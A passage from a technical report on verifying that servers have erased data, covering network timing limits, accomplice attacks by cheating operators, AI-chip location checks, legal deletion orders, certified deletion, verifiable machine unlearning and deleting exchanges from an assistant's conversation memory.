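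Ten milliseconds of jitter is more than a good connection usually has. *C-POD* (2026), which describes a system for sharing wireless test equipment through Amazon's cloud, measured an average jitter of 0.6 milliseconds between the cloud and a remote server. It stayed below 1 millisecond 95% of the time, with two spikes above 1.75 milliseconds. But these figures describe how unevenly neighbouring packets arrived during a short run, and a deadline also has to allow for rarer delays.

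Qian and colleagues tested such an allowance for an hour. Each sender estimated the delay within which 95% of its messages would reach the slowest of six servers, then added 20%. On a 40-millisecond route this would give a deadline of roughly 48 milliseconds. Only 0.012% of messages arrived late, but 91% of those went to one server, where about one message in 1,500 was late. At that rate, a verifier who sent 6,900 challenges, enough to detect a missing thousandth of the fill, would receive four or five late answers from an honest server. The verifier would therefore have to tolerate some late answers, as with a probe beside the server.

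Requests to an application take much longer to answer than bare packets. *Evaluating 5G-connected IoT for Power Line Temperature Prediction* (2026) reports that a client in Oslo with a fibre connection waited about 58 milliseconds on average for answers from cloud regions in Norway. Light could travel the length of Norway and back through fibre in less than 20 milliseconds. The delay from Kårvik over the mobile network was around 660 milliseconds. In *SLA-Constrained Carbon-Aware Routing in Geo-Distributed Serverless Clouds* (2026), calls to small programs on Amazon's cloud had a 95th-percentile delay of 196 milliseconds in Mumbai and 1,491 in Virginia, though each measurement session had only 19 usable calls. A verifier who timed such calls would need a deadline far longer than 50 milliseconds.

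For 12 of the 66 pairs of Google regions, Qian and colleagues found that messages would arrive sooner through a third region than by the direct route. Going through Salt Lake City, for example, would cut the time between Iowa and Las Vegas from 41.7 milliseconds to 29.0. A cheating operator could give the verifier an address in Salt Lake City, claim that it belonged to the server in Las Vegas, and gain almost 13 milliseconds on top of the jitter. The condition $s + j < \min(c, f)$ assumes that no cheater can shorten the path in this way.

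### A longer path prevents recomputation

The verifier can still stop the prover from recomputing missing labels, at a moderate cost. It should assume that a cheater has the full 50 milliseconds for hashing, because the server may be much closer than it appears. A nearby server could hold back its answers during earlier measurements to make the connection look slow, then use the waiting time to compute. At the 40.9 million hashes per second that Amodo Design measured, the cheater could calculate

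$$q = 40.9\times10^{6}\times0.05 = 2{,}045{,}000 \text{ hashes}.$$

The path length $\gamma$ must be a power of two above this number, so it rises from $2^{16}$ to $2^{21}$, or 2,097,152. With a path length of $2^k$, the prover calculates about $2(k^2+k+3)$ labels for each one it keeps. That count rises from 550 to 930, so the prover does about 1.7 times as much hashing.

| | Deadline of 1 millisecond | Deadline of 50 milliseconds |
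|---|---|---|
| Hashes one core can compute in time | 40,900 | 2,045,000 |
| Path length | 65,536 | 2,097,152 |
| Labels calculated per label kept | 550 | 930 |
| Size of each separately filled piece | 2 MiB | 64 MiB |
| Time to fill 130 GiB with 32 cores | 31 minutes | 52 minutes |
| Time for the verifier to calculate one piece on one core | 0.9 seconds | 48 seconds |

The new path is only 2.5% longer than the budget, so a prover with a slightly faster processor could cheat. Doubling the path length to $2^{22}$ adds about 9% to the work. If the verifier counts the hashes of all 32 cores, as in the theorem of Bursuc and colleagues, it needs a path length of $2^{26}$, and the fill takes about 78 minutes.

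The verifier's own work grows much more. With the long deadline, 130 GiB contains only 2,080 pieces instead of about 66,600, so 6,900 random challenges hit almost all of them. The verifier then has to calculate nearly the whole fill itself, which takes about 50 minutes on 32 cores instead of three minutes.

Sending random data may be easier. A connection of one gigabit per second can carry 130 GiB in about 19 minutes, which is less time than the prover needs to calculate its own fill. The prover also cannot recompute random data, however long the deadline is.

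### An accomplice fits inside the jitter

A longer path makes no difference to a prover who fetches missing labels from an accomplice. The only limit on fetching is the 10 milliseconds between the fastest honest answer and the deadline. Light in fibre covers about 100 kilometres and back in one millisecond, so the accomplice could be up to 1,000 kilometres beyond the server. If the accomplice is in the same hall, where an RDMA read takes one or two microseconds, the server could read from it at least 5,000 times in those 10 milliseconds. Even with the lower jitter figures, the accomplice could be 100 kilometres away for one millisecond of jitter and 10 kilometres away for a tenth of a millisecond.

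The security proof of Bursuc and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the accomplice can't help within a round. If the signals travelled through fibre, a correct answer within 50 milliseconds shows only that the label was within about 5,000 kilometres of the verifier. A circle of that radius covers around 15% of the Earth's surface.

On a rented server, the help may come from the same machine. Most cloud servers are virtual machines, created by provider software that divides one physical computer among several customers. A cheating provider can keep old data in memory it has not assigned to the server under test. The verifier sees only the amount of memory the provider chooses to show, and the hidden memory is as fast as the rest.

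Wiping a group of machines together solves the problem inside a closed building. Over the internet, the group would have to include every machine within 1,000 kilometres that the operator could use. Alternatively, someone at the site could disconnect the server from its neighbours. The server would still need its internet connection, which an accomplice could also use, so a trusted device in the building would have to let through only the verifier's messages. The 50-millisecond deadline would then be adequate.

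### Averaging millions of answers

If a single answer reveals nothing, the verifier might average many. Random delays partly cancel out, while the extra time for fetching a label remains. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise and $d$ the delay from fetching. After $N$ independent challenges, the average has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, so the delay reaches three standard errors when

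$$N = \left(\frac{3\sigma}{d}\right)^2.$$

For an RDMA read of 1.5 microseconds and one millisecond of noise, $N = (3000/1.5)^2$, or four million. The table assumes that the prover fetches every answer and that the verifier waits 40 milliseconds for each answer before sending the next challenge.

| Location of the accomplice | Extra delay | Challenges needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring server, by RDMA | 1.5 microseconds | 4,000,000 | 44 hours |
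| Next rack, by a slower connection | 10 microseconds | 90,000 | 1 hour |
| 10 kilometres away | 0.1 milliseconds | 900 | 36 seconds |
| 100 kilometres away | 1 millisecond | 9 | under 1 second |

Averaging could therefore help detect an accomplice in another city, but detecting one in the same hall is harder than it first appears. With a threshold halfway between the honest and dishonest averages, the verifier would misjudge about 7% of honest servers and 7% of dishonest ones. Reducing both error rates to one in a thousand takes 17 million challenges, or almost eight days. This assumes the verifier knows the honest average in advance. If it has to measure that average with equally noisy challenges, each of the two measurements needs twice as many challenges.

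A prover who fetches only a few labels is even harder to detect. If 1% of the fill is missing, the average delay falls to 15 nanoseconds and the required number of challenges rises by a factor of 10,000. Sending them one after another would take about 50 years. Overlapping them would save time, but packets sent close together wait in the same queues, so their delays would no longer be independent.

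Over such long periods, the network changes. Qian and colleagues saw six links change route within ten minutes, and the routes' delays differed by more than half a millisecond. If a detour of that size lasted for eight minutes of the 2,667 (about 44 hours), it would shift the average by the full 1.5 microseconds. No number of challenges would remove this error, because it affects thousands of answers in the same direction.

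The same limit affects attacks that try to learn a server's secret key from tiny differences in how long it takes to answer. *Opportunities and Limits of Remote Timing Attacks*, by Crosby and colleagues, describes an attack by Brumley and Boneh that used about 1.4 million queries to recover a key on a local network but didn't work across the internet.

### Using only the fastest answers

Queues can only add delay, so the fastest of many answers is a better measure of the route's shortest possible RTT than the average is. Suppose the delays above that minimum follow an exponential distribution with an average of one millisecond. The fastest of 1,000 answers is then, on average, only one microsecond above the minimum. A few thousand challenges could in principle show a difference that averaging would need millions to detect.

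Taking the fastest of many answers works for measuring how far away a machine is, but it works badly for checking the contents of a memory, because the verifier asks for different blocks in different challenges. A prover that stores 99% of the fill can answer most challenges honestly, so its fastest answer will almost certainly be an honest one. Asking for the same block a thousand times and taking the fastest answer doesn't solve this, because the prover can fetch a missing block once, store it in place of another, and answer the other 999 challenges from its own memory.

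### Who controls the baseline

The verifier needs a baseline for both the average and the minimum. It could get one by timing the prover while it is supposedly honest, then look for an increase later. A cheating prover can defeat this by waiting 1.5 microseconds before each answer during calibration. When it later fetches labels from its neighbour, it stops waiting, and the times stay the same. It could also fetch every answer from the start, so the baseline already includes the extra delay.

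To calculate the baseline from the length of the route, the verifier would need to know that length to within a few dozen metres, as well as the delay in every switch. An RTT of 40 milliseconds corresponds to about 4,000 kilometres of fibre in each direction. An extra 150 metres of cable, which a large data centre can easily contain between its entrance and a server, adds 1.5 microseconds to the round trip.

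Inside a monitored data centre, the verifier can calibrate a probe on identical hardware that it controls. To do the same for an internet connection, it would have to install its own machine beside the server, with the same cables and switches. But a verifier with that access could install a probe there instead and avoid the noisy part of the route.

Adding verifiers doesn't solve the baseline problem. If 100 verifiers measured the same server independently, each would need only 40,000 challenges instead of four million, which would take less than half an hour. But the added delay would be the same for all of them, and the prover could hide it from each in the same way.

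### A timed check over ten network links

Another possible fix is to make the computation long enough that the cheater's delays add up to more than the jitter. Kovah, Kallenberg and colleagues tested this on an office network in *New Results for Timing-Based Attestation* (2012). Their system, Checkmate, checks that security software on a Windows computer is unmodified. A server sends a random number, and the computer uses it in a checksum over the checking program's own code. The checksum takes 2.5 million steps and about 111 milliseconds, short enough that users shouldn't notice a pause.

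The researchers also wrote a cheating version that returned the right checksum from modified software. It needed 14 instructions for one part of each step, compared with five in the honest version. Overall, it took 1.7% longer, or about 1.9 milliseconds. They ran both versions on 31 identical Dell computers, with ten network links, six switches and three routers between the computers and the server. The honest version's response times had a standard deviation of at most 139 microseconds on all but one computer, and 436 microseconds on that one, so the cheating version's delay was clearly detectable.

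About 200 measurements of one clean computer were enough to calibrate limits that also suited the others. In the comparisons, no more than two honest measurements in a row fell outside those limits, so the server could avoid these false alarms by waiting for at least three in a row.

The whole network belonged to one site. For longer connections, Kovah and colleagues thought a check timed only by software would have to run for a prohibitively long time to overcome the jitter. They were partly concerned about interrupting office workers. But a 1.7% slowdown exceeds 10 milliseconds once the honest computation takes about 590 milliseconds, and interrupting a server for that long is acceptable when it is being wiped anyway.

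But the slowdown applies only to a cheater who does the work on the tested machine. When the researchers had a computer forward the request to an equally fast one on the same part of the network, the response time rose only from 109.9 to 111.5 milliseconds. A slower laptop answered 17 milliseconds sooner when it forwarded the request to the faster computer (111.3 instead of 128.3).

A longer computation makes this worse. If the honest computation takes 590 milliseconds, an accomplice whose processor is 2% faster saves almost 12 milliseconds, which is more than the forwarding takes. Kovah and colleagues suggest watching the local network for messages to other computers during the check, since an honest computer should send none, but a verifier connecting over the internet can't see that traffic.

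They also tried timing the check with the computer's TPM, a small security chip that can sign its own counter's time. This removes the network from the measurement, but each check took about 1.3 seconds, and chips of the same model gave different times. The counter was also too coarse to detect forwarding, averaging 844.25 ticks for honest runs and 844.87 for forwarded ones.

*Catching the Cuckoo* (2017) tries to detect a cheater who forwards requests for the TPM's signature to a TPM in another machine. An ordinary smart card requests the signatures, and the protocol uses the TPM's own time records to check whether they took too long. The experiments showed that timing could reveal the forwarding at practical link speeds. However, the check detects only forwarded signature requests, so an answer about the contents of memory could still come from elsewhere.

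Timing works better when the honest and dishonest cases differ by milliseconds. The test by Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues for cloud files has this advantage, because hard disks typically need several milliseconds to find a block. But slow disks also make it hard to establish where the file is, because in the five milliseconds a disk might need to find a block, a provider could fetch it from the RAM of a machine up to 500 kilometres away.

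### Locating a machine from several places

Adding verifiers can show roughly where the machine that answers is, though it can't expose an accomplice in the same hall. Each verifier's fastest RTT gives a maximum distance, so the machine must lie within a circle around that verifier. With verifiers in several places, it must lie in the smaller area where their circles overlap. Policy researchers want to use this to enforce export controls on AI chips, and their work is the best recent evidence of what timing can achieve over the internet.

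*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed the method, in which chips would respond to trusted "landmark" servers at known places. It used Japan and China as a case study.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that developers have already built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100. The landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and the chip's software would cost less than $1 million to develop. Nvidia is developing its own version, optional software that can indicate which country a chip is in, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. In March 2026, a US House committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location check on exported AI chips.

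Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured how precise this timing is on rented GPU servers. They used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices, to time connections to a server with an Nvidia B200. Of the 169 devices that responded, they excluded one because its RTT was impossibly short for its registered location. Using the other 168, they placed the server within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. The nearest device had an RTT of 0.79 milliseconds, so the server could be at most 79 kilometres from it.

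The result depended heavily on having measuring devices nearby. A server with an older V100 GPU was further from the nearest device, and the precision was 270 kilometres. In another set-up, the researchers obtained round-trip times for only 30 of 48 landmarks, and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometres. This test ruled out nine of the 11 false locations but couldn't distinguish Sofia, the claimed site, from Reykjavik.

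These precisions are enough for some export controls but far too coarse for checking an erasure:

| Test | What it detected | Round-trip time | Distance in fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpay and Alpay, few landmarks | Location of a server | 32 milliseconds | 3,168 kilometres |
| Alpay and Alpay, V100 | Location of a server | 2.7 milliseconds | 270 kilometres |
| Kovah and colleagues | Extra instructions in a checksum | 1.9 milliseconds | 190 kilometres |
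| Alpay and Alpay, B200 | Location of a server | 0.44 milliseconds | 44 kilometres |
| Needed to expose an RDMA read | Help from a neighbouring server | 1.5 microseconds | 150 metres |

Even the best of these location measurements is about 300 times too coarse for an erasure check. An accomplice in the same city makes such a check worthless, though it does no harm if the verifier only wants to know which country a chip is in.

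The circles also assume that signals travel at two-thirds of the speed of light, as they do in fibre. Radio signals in air travel about 50% faster, so the 79-kilometre circle would have to grow to 118 kilometres to rule out cheating over a radio link. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that satellite links could make location checks more accurate and secure, but they would require antennas at the data centre. Avellar and Grunewald warn that operators could shorten the delay with private fibre, lengthen it with detours or take over a landmark server. They recommend a dense network of landmarks near the places where smuggling is most likely.

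A location check also has to establish which machine answered. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each GPU by small physical differences rather than by a secret key, which an operator might extract from the chip. Their method identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests.

Alpay and Alpay combine the measured location with a similar fingerprint, based on how long different parts of a GPU take to reach its memory. They argue that this prevents a distant GPU from using a well-placed machine to answer for it. For the B200, however, the timed replies came from an open network port and a separate program measured the fingerprint, so a cheater could put the machine with the port in one place and the GPU in another. To rule this out, a verifier would have to make the GPU itself take part in each timed answer. Even then, the fingerprint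 would identify only the GPU, which could still get the missing parts of the fill from the server next to it.

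## What a wipe shows about deleted weights, deleted data and unlearned content

Even if a verifier has solved every timing problem and knows that a server's memory holds only the fill, the operator may still have to delete more. Several companies already have a legal duty to delete data or AI models, and such a duty normally covers all of a company's copies, not just the copies on one machine.

### What proof deletion orders accept

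Everalbum, which made the photo app Ever, used its users' photos to develop face recognition. It settled with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2021. Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, the company had 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. It had 90 days to delete "face embeddings", lists of numbers that describe a face, unless the user had agreed to their creation. The 90-day deadline also applied to "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the users' biometric data.

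For each of these, the company had to confirm the deletion to the FTC in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC could also demand further sworn reports, interview employees who agreed to talk and have its staff pose as customers. The deletion clauses did not require anyone to test a machine. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the company (by then called Paravision) confirmed in a January 2022 compliance report that it had deleted the models.

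The FTC also accepted a sworn statement as evidence of deletion from WW and Kurbo, which had collected children's data through an app. The settlement required the companies to delete any models built with that data (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information*, 2022).

In April 2026 Clarifai, a maker of face-recognition software, said it had deleted 3 million photos that the dating site OkCupid had given it in 2014. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified this to the FTC. Clarifai also told the office of a member of Congress that it had deleted any models trained on the photos. It did not respond when Reuters asked how many models there were and how long they had been used.

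The AI developer Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires it to destroy the downloaded files, and any copies that originate from them, within 30 days of final judgment. It must then certify the destruction in writing to the lawyers for the authors and publishers. Anthropic may keep scanned copies of the same books, so finding a book's text on its disks would not prove a breach. It may also keep anything the law requires it to preserve.

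The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). One author had asked for AI models to be deleted too, but the judge rejected this as beyond the scope of the settlement. The order also quotes Anthropic's statement that no part of the two pirated collections was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially.

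| Company | What it had to delete, or said it had deleted | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum | Photos, videos, face embeddings and models | Sworn statement for each |
| WW and Kurbo | Children's data collected without parental consent; models built with children's data | Written statement for the data, sworn statement for the models |
| Clarifai | 3 million photos; models trained on them | Certification to the FTC for the photos, statement to a lawmaker's office for the models |
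| Anthropic | Pirated book files and copies of them | Written certification to the other side's lawyers |

In all four cases, the evidence is the company's word. Perjury is a crime, so a sworn statement gives the person who signs it a strong reason to check. It can also cover every copy the company knows of, wherever it is stored. A timed wipe works even if the operator is lying, but it covers only the machines in the test. It could therefore support a sworn statement but not replace it.

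Orders to delete models may become rarer. On the day the FTC announced its settlement with OkCupid, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures" but that all options remained available, according to the legal news service Law360.

### Copies outside the wiped machine

A cloud provider that runs a popular model may have copies of its weights in many places:

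- the HBM and RAM of every server that runs the model
- the disks of those servers, so that they can restart quickly
- a shared storage system, which usually keeps several replicas in case a disk fails
- backups, which may outlive the original by months
- data centres in other regions
- the machines of customers or partners who received the model.

There may also be earlier versions saved during training, compressed versions, and new models made by training the old one further. A duty like Everalbum's would cover all of these, although their files may have almost no bytes in common.

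A 400-gigabit-per-second link can transfer a copy of a 140-gigabyte model in 2.8 seconds, far less than the 43 minutes Amodo Design estimated for wiping one tray's volatile memory.

A wipe says nothing about a copy made earlier, because an operator with such a copy can fill its memory as honestly, and answer as quickly, as an operator without one. In terms of probability,

$$\frac{P(\text{copy}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{no copy}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{copy})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{no copy})}\times\frac{P(\text{copy})}{P(\text{no copy})},$$

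and the first fraction on the right is 1. A verifier who thought before the wipe that there was a 30% chance of a hidden copy should still think so afterwards. The fraction could even be slightly above 1, because an operator with a safe copy elsewhere has no reason to cheat in the wipe.

The FTC alleged, for example, that OkCupid had shared photos with Clarifai, which was not a service provider, business partner or affiliate. Wiping every server at OkCupid would have left Clarifai's copy untouched.

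Quantum physics can, in principle, rule out an earlier copy. Nobody can make an exact copy of an unknown quantum state, and cryptographers have used this to design "certified deletion". The sender stores random bits in single particles, such as photons. There are two ways to measure each particle, one that reveals the bit and one that gives a random result and destroys the bit. The sender secretly chooses which measurement will reveal the bit in each particle. The particles that are read with one measurement hold the key to an encrypted message, and those that are read with the other serve as a check.

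To delete the message, the receiver measures every particle in the second way and sends back the results. This destroys the key, which the sender can confirm from the results for the check particles. A receiver who had already measured all the particles in the first way to get the key would have only random results for the check particles. With 100 check particles, the chance of guessing every result correctly is $2^{-100}$.

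Certified deletion works only for a message that the receiver hasn't read. To run a model, a GPU has to read the weights as ordinary numbers, which anyone can copy. The method could protect an encrypted model that a company stores but never uses, but it can't show that a company has deleted a model it has been running.

Destroying an encryption key is a more practical way to reach distant copies. If the operator stored the weights only in encrypted form, destroying the key makes every copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. The verifier has to trust that the operator encrypted every stored copy, that nobody saved the decrypted weights while the GPUs were using them, and that no copy of the key survives. A PoSE does little to show that the key is gone, because the key may be only 32 bytes long, the size of one label. With 4.4 billion labels in a 130 GiB memory, detecting a single missing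 label would take about 30 billion rounds with the usual one-in-a-thousand risk of failure. At one millisecond per round, that is almost a year, and the test still wouldn't detect a key stored elsewhere, such as on paper. A tamper-resistant chip that creates the key and never releases it would reduce the problem, but the verifier would then have to trust the chip's maker.

Hardware attestation relies on such a chip too. A processor measures the software it is running and signs the result with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. It could sign a record that an approved deletion program had run, and the verifier would need no deadline, because an accomplice without the key can't forge the signature. Attestation can also cover the time before the deletion. If the decrypted weights have only ever existed inside attested processors, running software that cannot export them, there is no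 earlier copy. But the verifier has to trust the manufacturer, the approved software and the chip's resistance to an operator who can take it apart. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2025) also raises concerns including limited protected memory, the difficulty of covering work done on GPUs, and "side channels" such as timing or power use, which can leak secrets.

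### Wiping and reloading a known set of machines

A timed wipe is most useful when the verifier knows which machines have held the weights and has limited what could leave them, for example by monitoring the cables. The wipe can then give those machines a clean start, much as Perito and Tsudik's secure code update does for a sensor. The verifier first disconnects all the machines and wipes them together. The operator then loads approved software and a declared set of weights over a single link, where a device that both sides trust hashes the incoming file. If the hash matches the one the operator declared earlier, the verifier can confirm that the machines received exactly the declared model without seeing the weights.

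A matching hash shows that two files are identical, but not that they are harmless. An operator could add a tiny amount to every weight of a forbidden model and declare the result as a new model. The hash would be different, but the model would behave almost exactly as before. A declared model can also carry hidden data. By replacing the last bit of each of 70 billion weights, the operator could hide 8.75 gigabytes, enough for a second model with 4 billion two-byte weights, probably without much effect on the first. The verifier can prevent this by accepting only files that come from someone else or whose hashes the operator registered before it had anything to hide.

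A reloaded model of 140 gigabytes also leaves more than 99% of a GB200 tray's memory and disk free, so the operator could bring the old weights back as soon as the verifier reconnects the machines. The verifier could leave the fill in any space the new model doesn't need and keep sending challenges, but it would have to leave free the working memory that a running model needs for each conversation.

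A company in Everalbum's position could use this procedure to replace its old model with one trained only on photos that users had agreed to share. The regulator would then know that the old model was gone from these machines, but it would still have to take the company's word that no copies existed elsewhere and that the new model was trained only on those photos.

### Why timing and inspection cannot confirm unlearning

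Replacing a whole model because of a few photos can be very expensive. Machine unlearning is meant to avoid this by changing the existing model so that it no longer reflects the chosen data. A PoSE cannot confirm that unlearning has worked, because filling the memory destroys everything the model has learned.

Timing a model's answers doesn't show whether content was unlearned either. A cheating prover in a PoSE is slow because it is missing data, but a model that still contains the content isn't missing anything. It has the same number of weights as a model that has unlearned the content, and it normally does the same calculations for each word. The verifier also can't ask for the block that contains a certain photo, because training spreads the photo's influence over many weights.

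Inspecting the weights instead may not reveal whether a model was trained on the deleted data. Suppose a model has a single weight, which is the average of its training data. From the numbers 2, 4 and 6, it learns the value 4. If the operator deletes the 4 and retrains the model on 2 and 6, the weight is still 4, so nobody can tell from it whether the operator used the deleted number.

Eisenhofer and colleagues cite studies by Shumailov and colleagues and by Thudi and colleagues that found the same can happen in realistic training. Other records in a dataset can approximate the deleted record's contribution. Even if the operator hands over the weights, random seeds and remaining data, and an auditor repeats the training and gets the same result, the operator may have used the deleted record the first time.

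Whether a model was trained on a deleted record can matter even if the model is identical to one trained without it. Everalbum, for example, had to delete models developed even "in part" with its users' data. Whether a model falls under that definition depends on its history, which can't be determined from the weights alone. If the only concern is privacy, and the operator did not choose the remaining data to imitate the deleted record, it is reasonable to say that such a model has nothing left to remove.

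Some researchers have tried to test unlearning through the model's behaviour. Users plant a hidden trigger in their own data, so that a model trained on it reacts to the trigger in a recognisable way. If the reaction disappears after the deletion request, the operator has probably unlearned the data. Eisenhofer and colleagues object that nobody has a theory of when such tests work.

### Proving that the operator ran the unlearning program

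Eisenhofer and colleagues propose that the operator prove what it did, instead of leaving others to infer it from the result. Their framework assumes the operator may cheat at any stage, including the initial training, because a proof of correct unlearning would be worthless if the operator had lied about the original training data.

Before any training, the operator and the users agree on three programs, which set up the model, train it on new records and unlearn old ones. The operator then works in rounds, each of which either adds or deletes records. At the end of each round, it publishes four hashes, one each for the model, the program's working data, the list of training records and the list of deleted records. These commit the operator to particular contents without revealing them.

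With the hashes comes a SNARK, a kind of cryptographic proof that a program produced a certain output from a certain input. Anyone can check it without seeing the private data. It establishes that

- the new model is the output of the agreed program, applied to the previous state and the records in question
- no record is on both lists
- the operator has removed nothing from the list of deleted records.

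A user who asked for a deletion gets a short proof that the record is on the deleted list. That list has no records in common with the list of training data, so the record cannot be in the training data.

The security proof is about an operator who puts a record back. Let $D_i$ be the training data after round $i$. The operator wins if all its proofs pass the users' checks and some record $d$ satisfies

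$$d \in D_{k-1}, \qquad d \notin D_k, \qquad d \in D_\ell \quad \text{for some } \ell > k.$$

Eisenhofer and colleagues proved that the chance of this is negligible if the SNARK is secure and nobody can find two inputs with the same hash.

The guarantee is only as good as the unlearning program. The safest program trains the model again from the beginning without the deleted records. A cheaper one, called amnesiac unlearning, stores every change $\Delta_{e,d}$ that record $d$ caused in the weights $\theta$ during pass $e$ of the training, and later subtracts them:

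$$\theta' = \theta - \sum_{e} \Delta_{e,d}.$$

This removes the record's direct effect, but each change also affected later changes, and those effects remain. A third method runs the training in reverse for the chosen records, adjusting the weights so that the model does worse on them. For the two methods that need less computation, a valid proof shows that the operator followed the procedure, but not that the record's influence is gone.

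An operator who controls some user accounts could also bring deleted content back without breaking any rule that the proof enforces. Each entry in the list of deleted records combines the data with an identifier for the user who supplied it, and the proof compares hashes. The same photo under another user's name, or with one pixel changed, would therefore count as a different record.

### The cost of the proofs

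Eisenhofer and colleagues tested the framework on a server with two Intel processors and 256 gigabytes of RAM. In the main comparison, they trained a linear regression, one of the simplest models in statistics, in three passes over 100 artificial records of ten numbers each. They then deleted ten of the records.

| | Full retraining | Amnesiac unlearning | Reversed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving the training | 4 min 32 s | 4 min 32 s | 4 min 31 s |
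| Checking that proof | 1 min 36 s | 1 min 37 s | 1 min 35 s |
| Proving the unlearning | 4 min 58 s | 2 min 18 s | 53 s |
| Checking that proof | 1 min 48 s | 49 s | 20 s |

Another version of the proof system cuts the time to check a training proof to less than one second, but the operator needs about 34 minutes to produce the proof, and each user needs about eight minutes of one-time preparation. Proving that an individual record is on the deleted list takes less than a second either way.

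The time rises quickly for larger models. A neural network with four hidden neurons and about 50 weights took 24 minutes to prove and almost seven minutes to check. For both models, the operator could prove roughly ten to twelve single-weight updates per second. At that speed, proving one update of every weight in a model with 70 billion weights would take around 200 years, and training requires a great many such updates. Eisenhofer and colleagues mention newer proof systems for neural networks that could fit into the framework, and they expect any progress in this area to make it faster. For now, though, the framework suits small statistical models, such as one a hospital might build from patient records.

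### The old model can stay

Nothing in the framework stops the operator from saving the old weights before unlearning and continuing to use them. The proofs establish that a new model exists and that its declared training data doesn't include the record. Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest combining the framework with "verifiable inference", a proof that a given answer came from the latest model. This would protect people who receive answers with such a proof, but the operator could still run the old model privately or give it to somebody else.

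The deleted record may also survive, so the users have to keep checking every later round, or leave this to an auditor or an honest majority of the other users. Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest that a proof of secure erasure (PoSE) could make this unnecessary, because an operator who no longer has the record can't train on it again. They add that secure erasure is itself a difficult problem. A PoSE on one server would not be enough, since the operator could fetch the record from a backup. It would have to cover every place where the record might be.

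The two kinds of proof complement each other when the verifier controls a known set of machines. The operator could prove that it trained a new model without the record, then wipe the machines and load the new weights, whose hash is already part of the training proof. The verifier would then know how the operator made the new model and that the old one was no longer on those machines.

### Deleting one exchange from an assistant's memory

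Selective deletion should be easier for information that has a known location. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, studied this for the memory an AI assistant builds up during a conversation. As a language model reads text, it computes and stores vectors called keys and values, so it can refer back to earlier text when it writes a reply. These vectors are separate from the weights, which don't change during the conversation.

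Ramesh modified Gemma 3, an openly available model from Google, to record which stored vectors belong to which exchange. A "gate" gives each vector a coefficient that strengthens, weakens or blocks its effect on the reply. When the user asks the assistant to forget an exchange, the system excludes that exchange's vectors and recalculates the coefficients for the rest. The coefficients must add up to one, and each has a fixed upper limit that allows the system to exclude at most 30% of the vectors. To exclude more, it has to rebuild the memory.

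In one test conversation, a user said they had been pre-approved for a $350,000 mortgage and later updated the amount to $400,000. When asked for the amount, the model answered $400,000, and it gave the same answer after being told to forget the update. After Ramesh deleted the later exchange from memory, the model answered $350,000.

Excluding an exchange's vectors may not remove every trace of it, because the model computed later vectors after reading it. Ramesh therefore compared the edited memory with two others. The first used coefficients recalculated from scratch for the same remaining vectors, to check whether the system had carried out the edit correctly. The second came from running the model again on the conversation without the exchange, to show what the memory would be like if it had never contained the exchange.

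The edit was accurate. In 32 tests on the version of Gemma with 4 billion weights, the results differed from those of the fresh calculation by less than a ten-thousandth of the tolerance Ramesh set in advance. The gate made this version slightly worse at predicting text, lowering its performance score by 1.9%. The model could recall six of eight test records well enough for the experiments, both with and without the gate. With the same settings, the gate reduced that number from seven to three for the version with 1 billion weights and from six to five for the version with 12 billion, whose prediction score also became 11.7% worse.

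Ramesh tested whether the model would reveal deleted information by asking it 18 questions about the six records, each 200 times, and counting the questions for which the exact answer appeared at least once. A second test used 96 longer conversations, in 32 groups of three similar ones.

| Condition | Questions that revealed the answer (of 18) | Conversations that revealed it (of 96) |
|---|---|---|
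| Instruction to forget | 18 | 54 |
| Edited memory | 3 | 15 |
| Memory that never contained the exchange | 3 | 13 |

The edit clearly worked better than the instruction. The model also "revealed" some answers when its memory had never contained the exchange, because it could guess them or find them elsewhere in the conversation. The difference between 15 and 13 is too small to show that the edited memory leaks more, but Ramesh also warns against concluding that the two are equivalent. The model recalled other facts poorly in every condition. It gave the expected answer to questions about retained information in 44 of the 96 conversations after the edit, and in 46 when the exchange had never been there.

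A more sensitive test did find traces. An attacker who could see the probabilities that the model assigned to possible answers tried to tell edited memories from those that had never contained the record. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect success 1. When Ramesh pooled the results for 16 records, the attack scored 0.517, but it scored above 0.5 on every individual record, with a median of 0.67 and a maximum of 0.73. In a pilot with 16 conversations, the edit also made the deleted answer almost six times less likely than in a memory that had never contained it, which could itself reveal the deletion.

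In a timing test on eight records, the edit took a median of 25.1 seconds, about as long as rebuilding the modified model's memory from scratch (24.9 seconds). The original Gemma, without a gate, could rebuild its memory in 0.7 seconds. Ramesh notes that the timed version of the edit did more recalculation than necessary, so a better one might be quicker. But if the operator still has the text of the conversation, having the model reread it without the unwanted exchange is simpler and leaves no traces in the later vectors.

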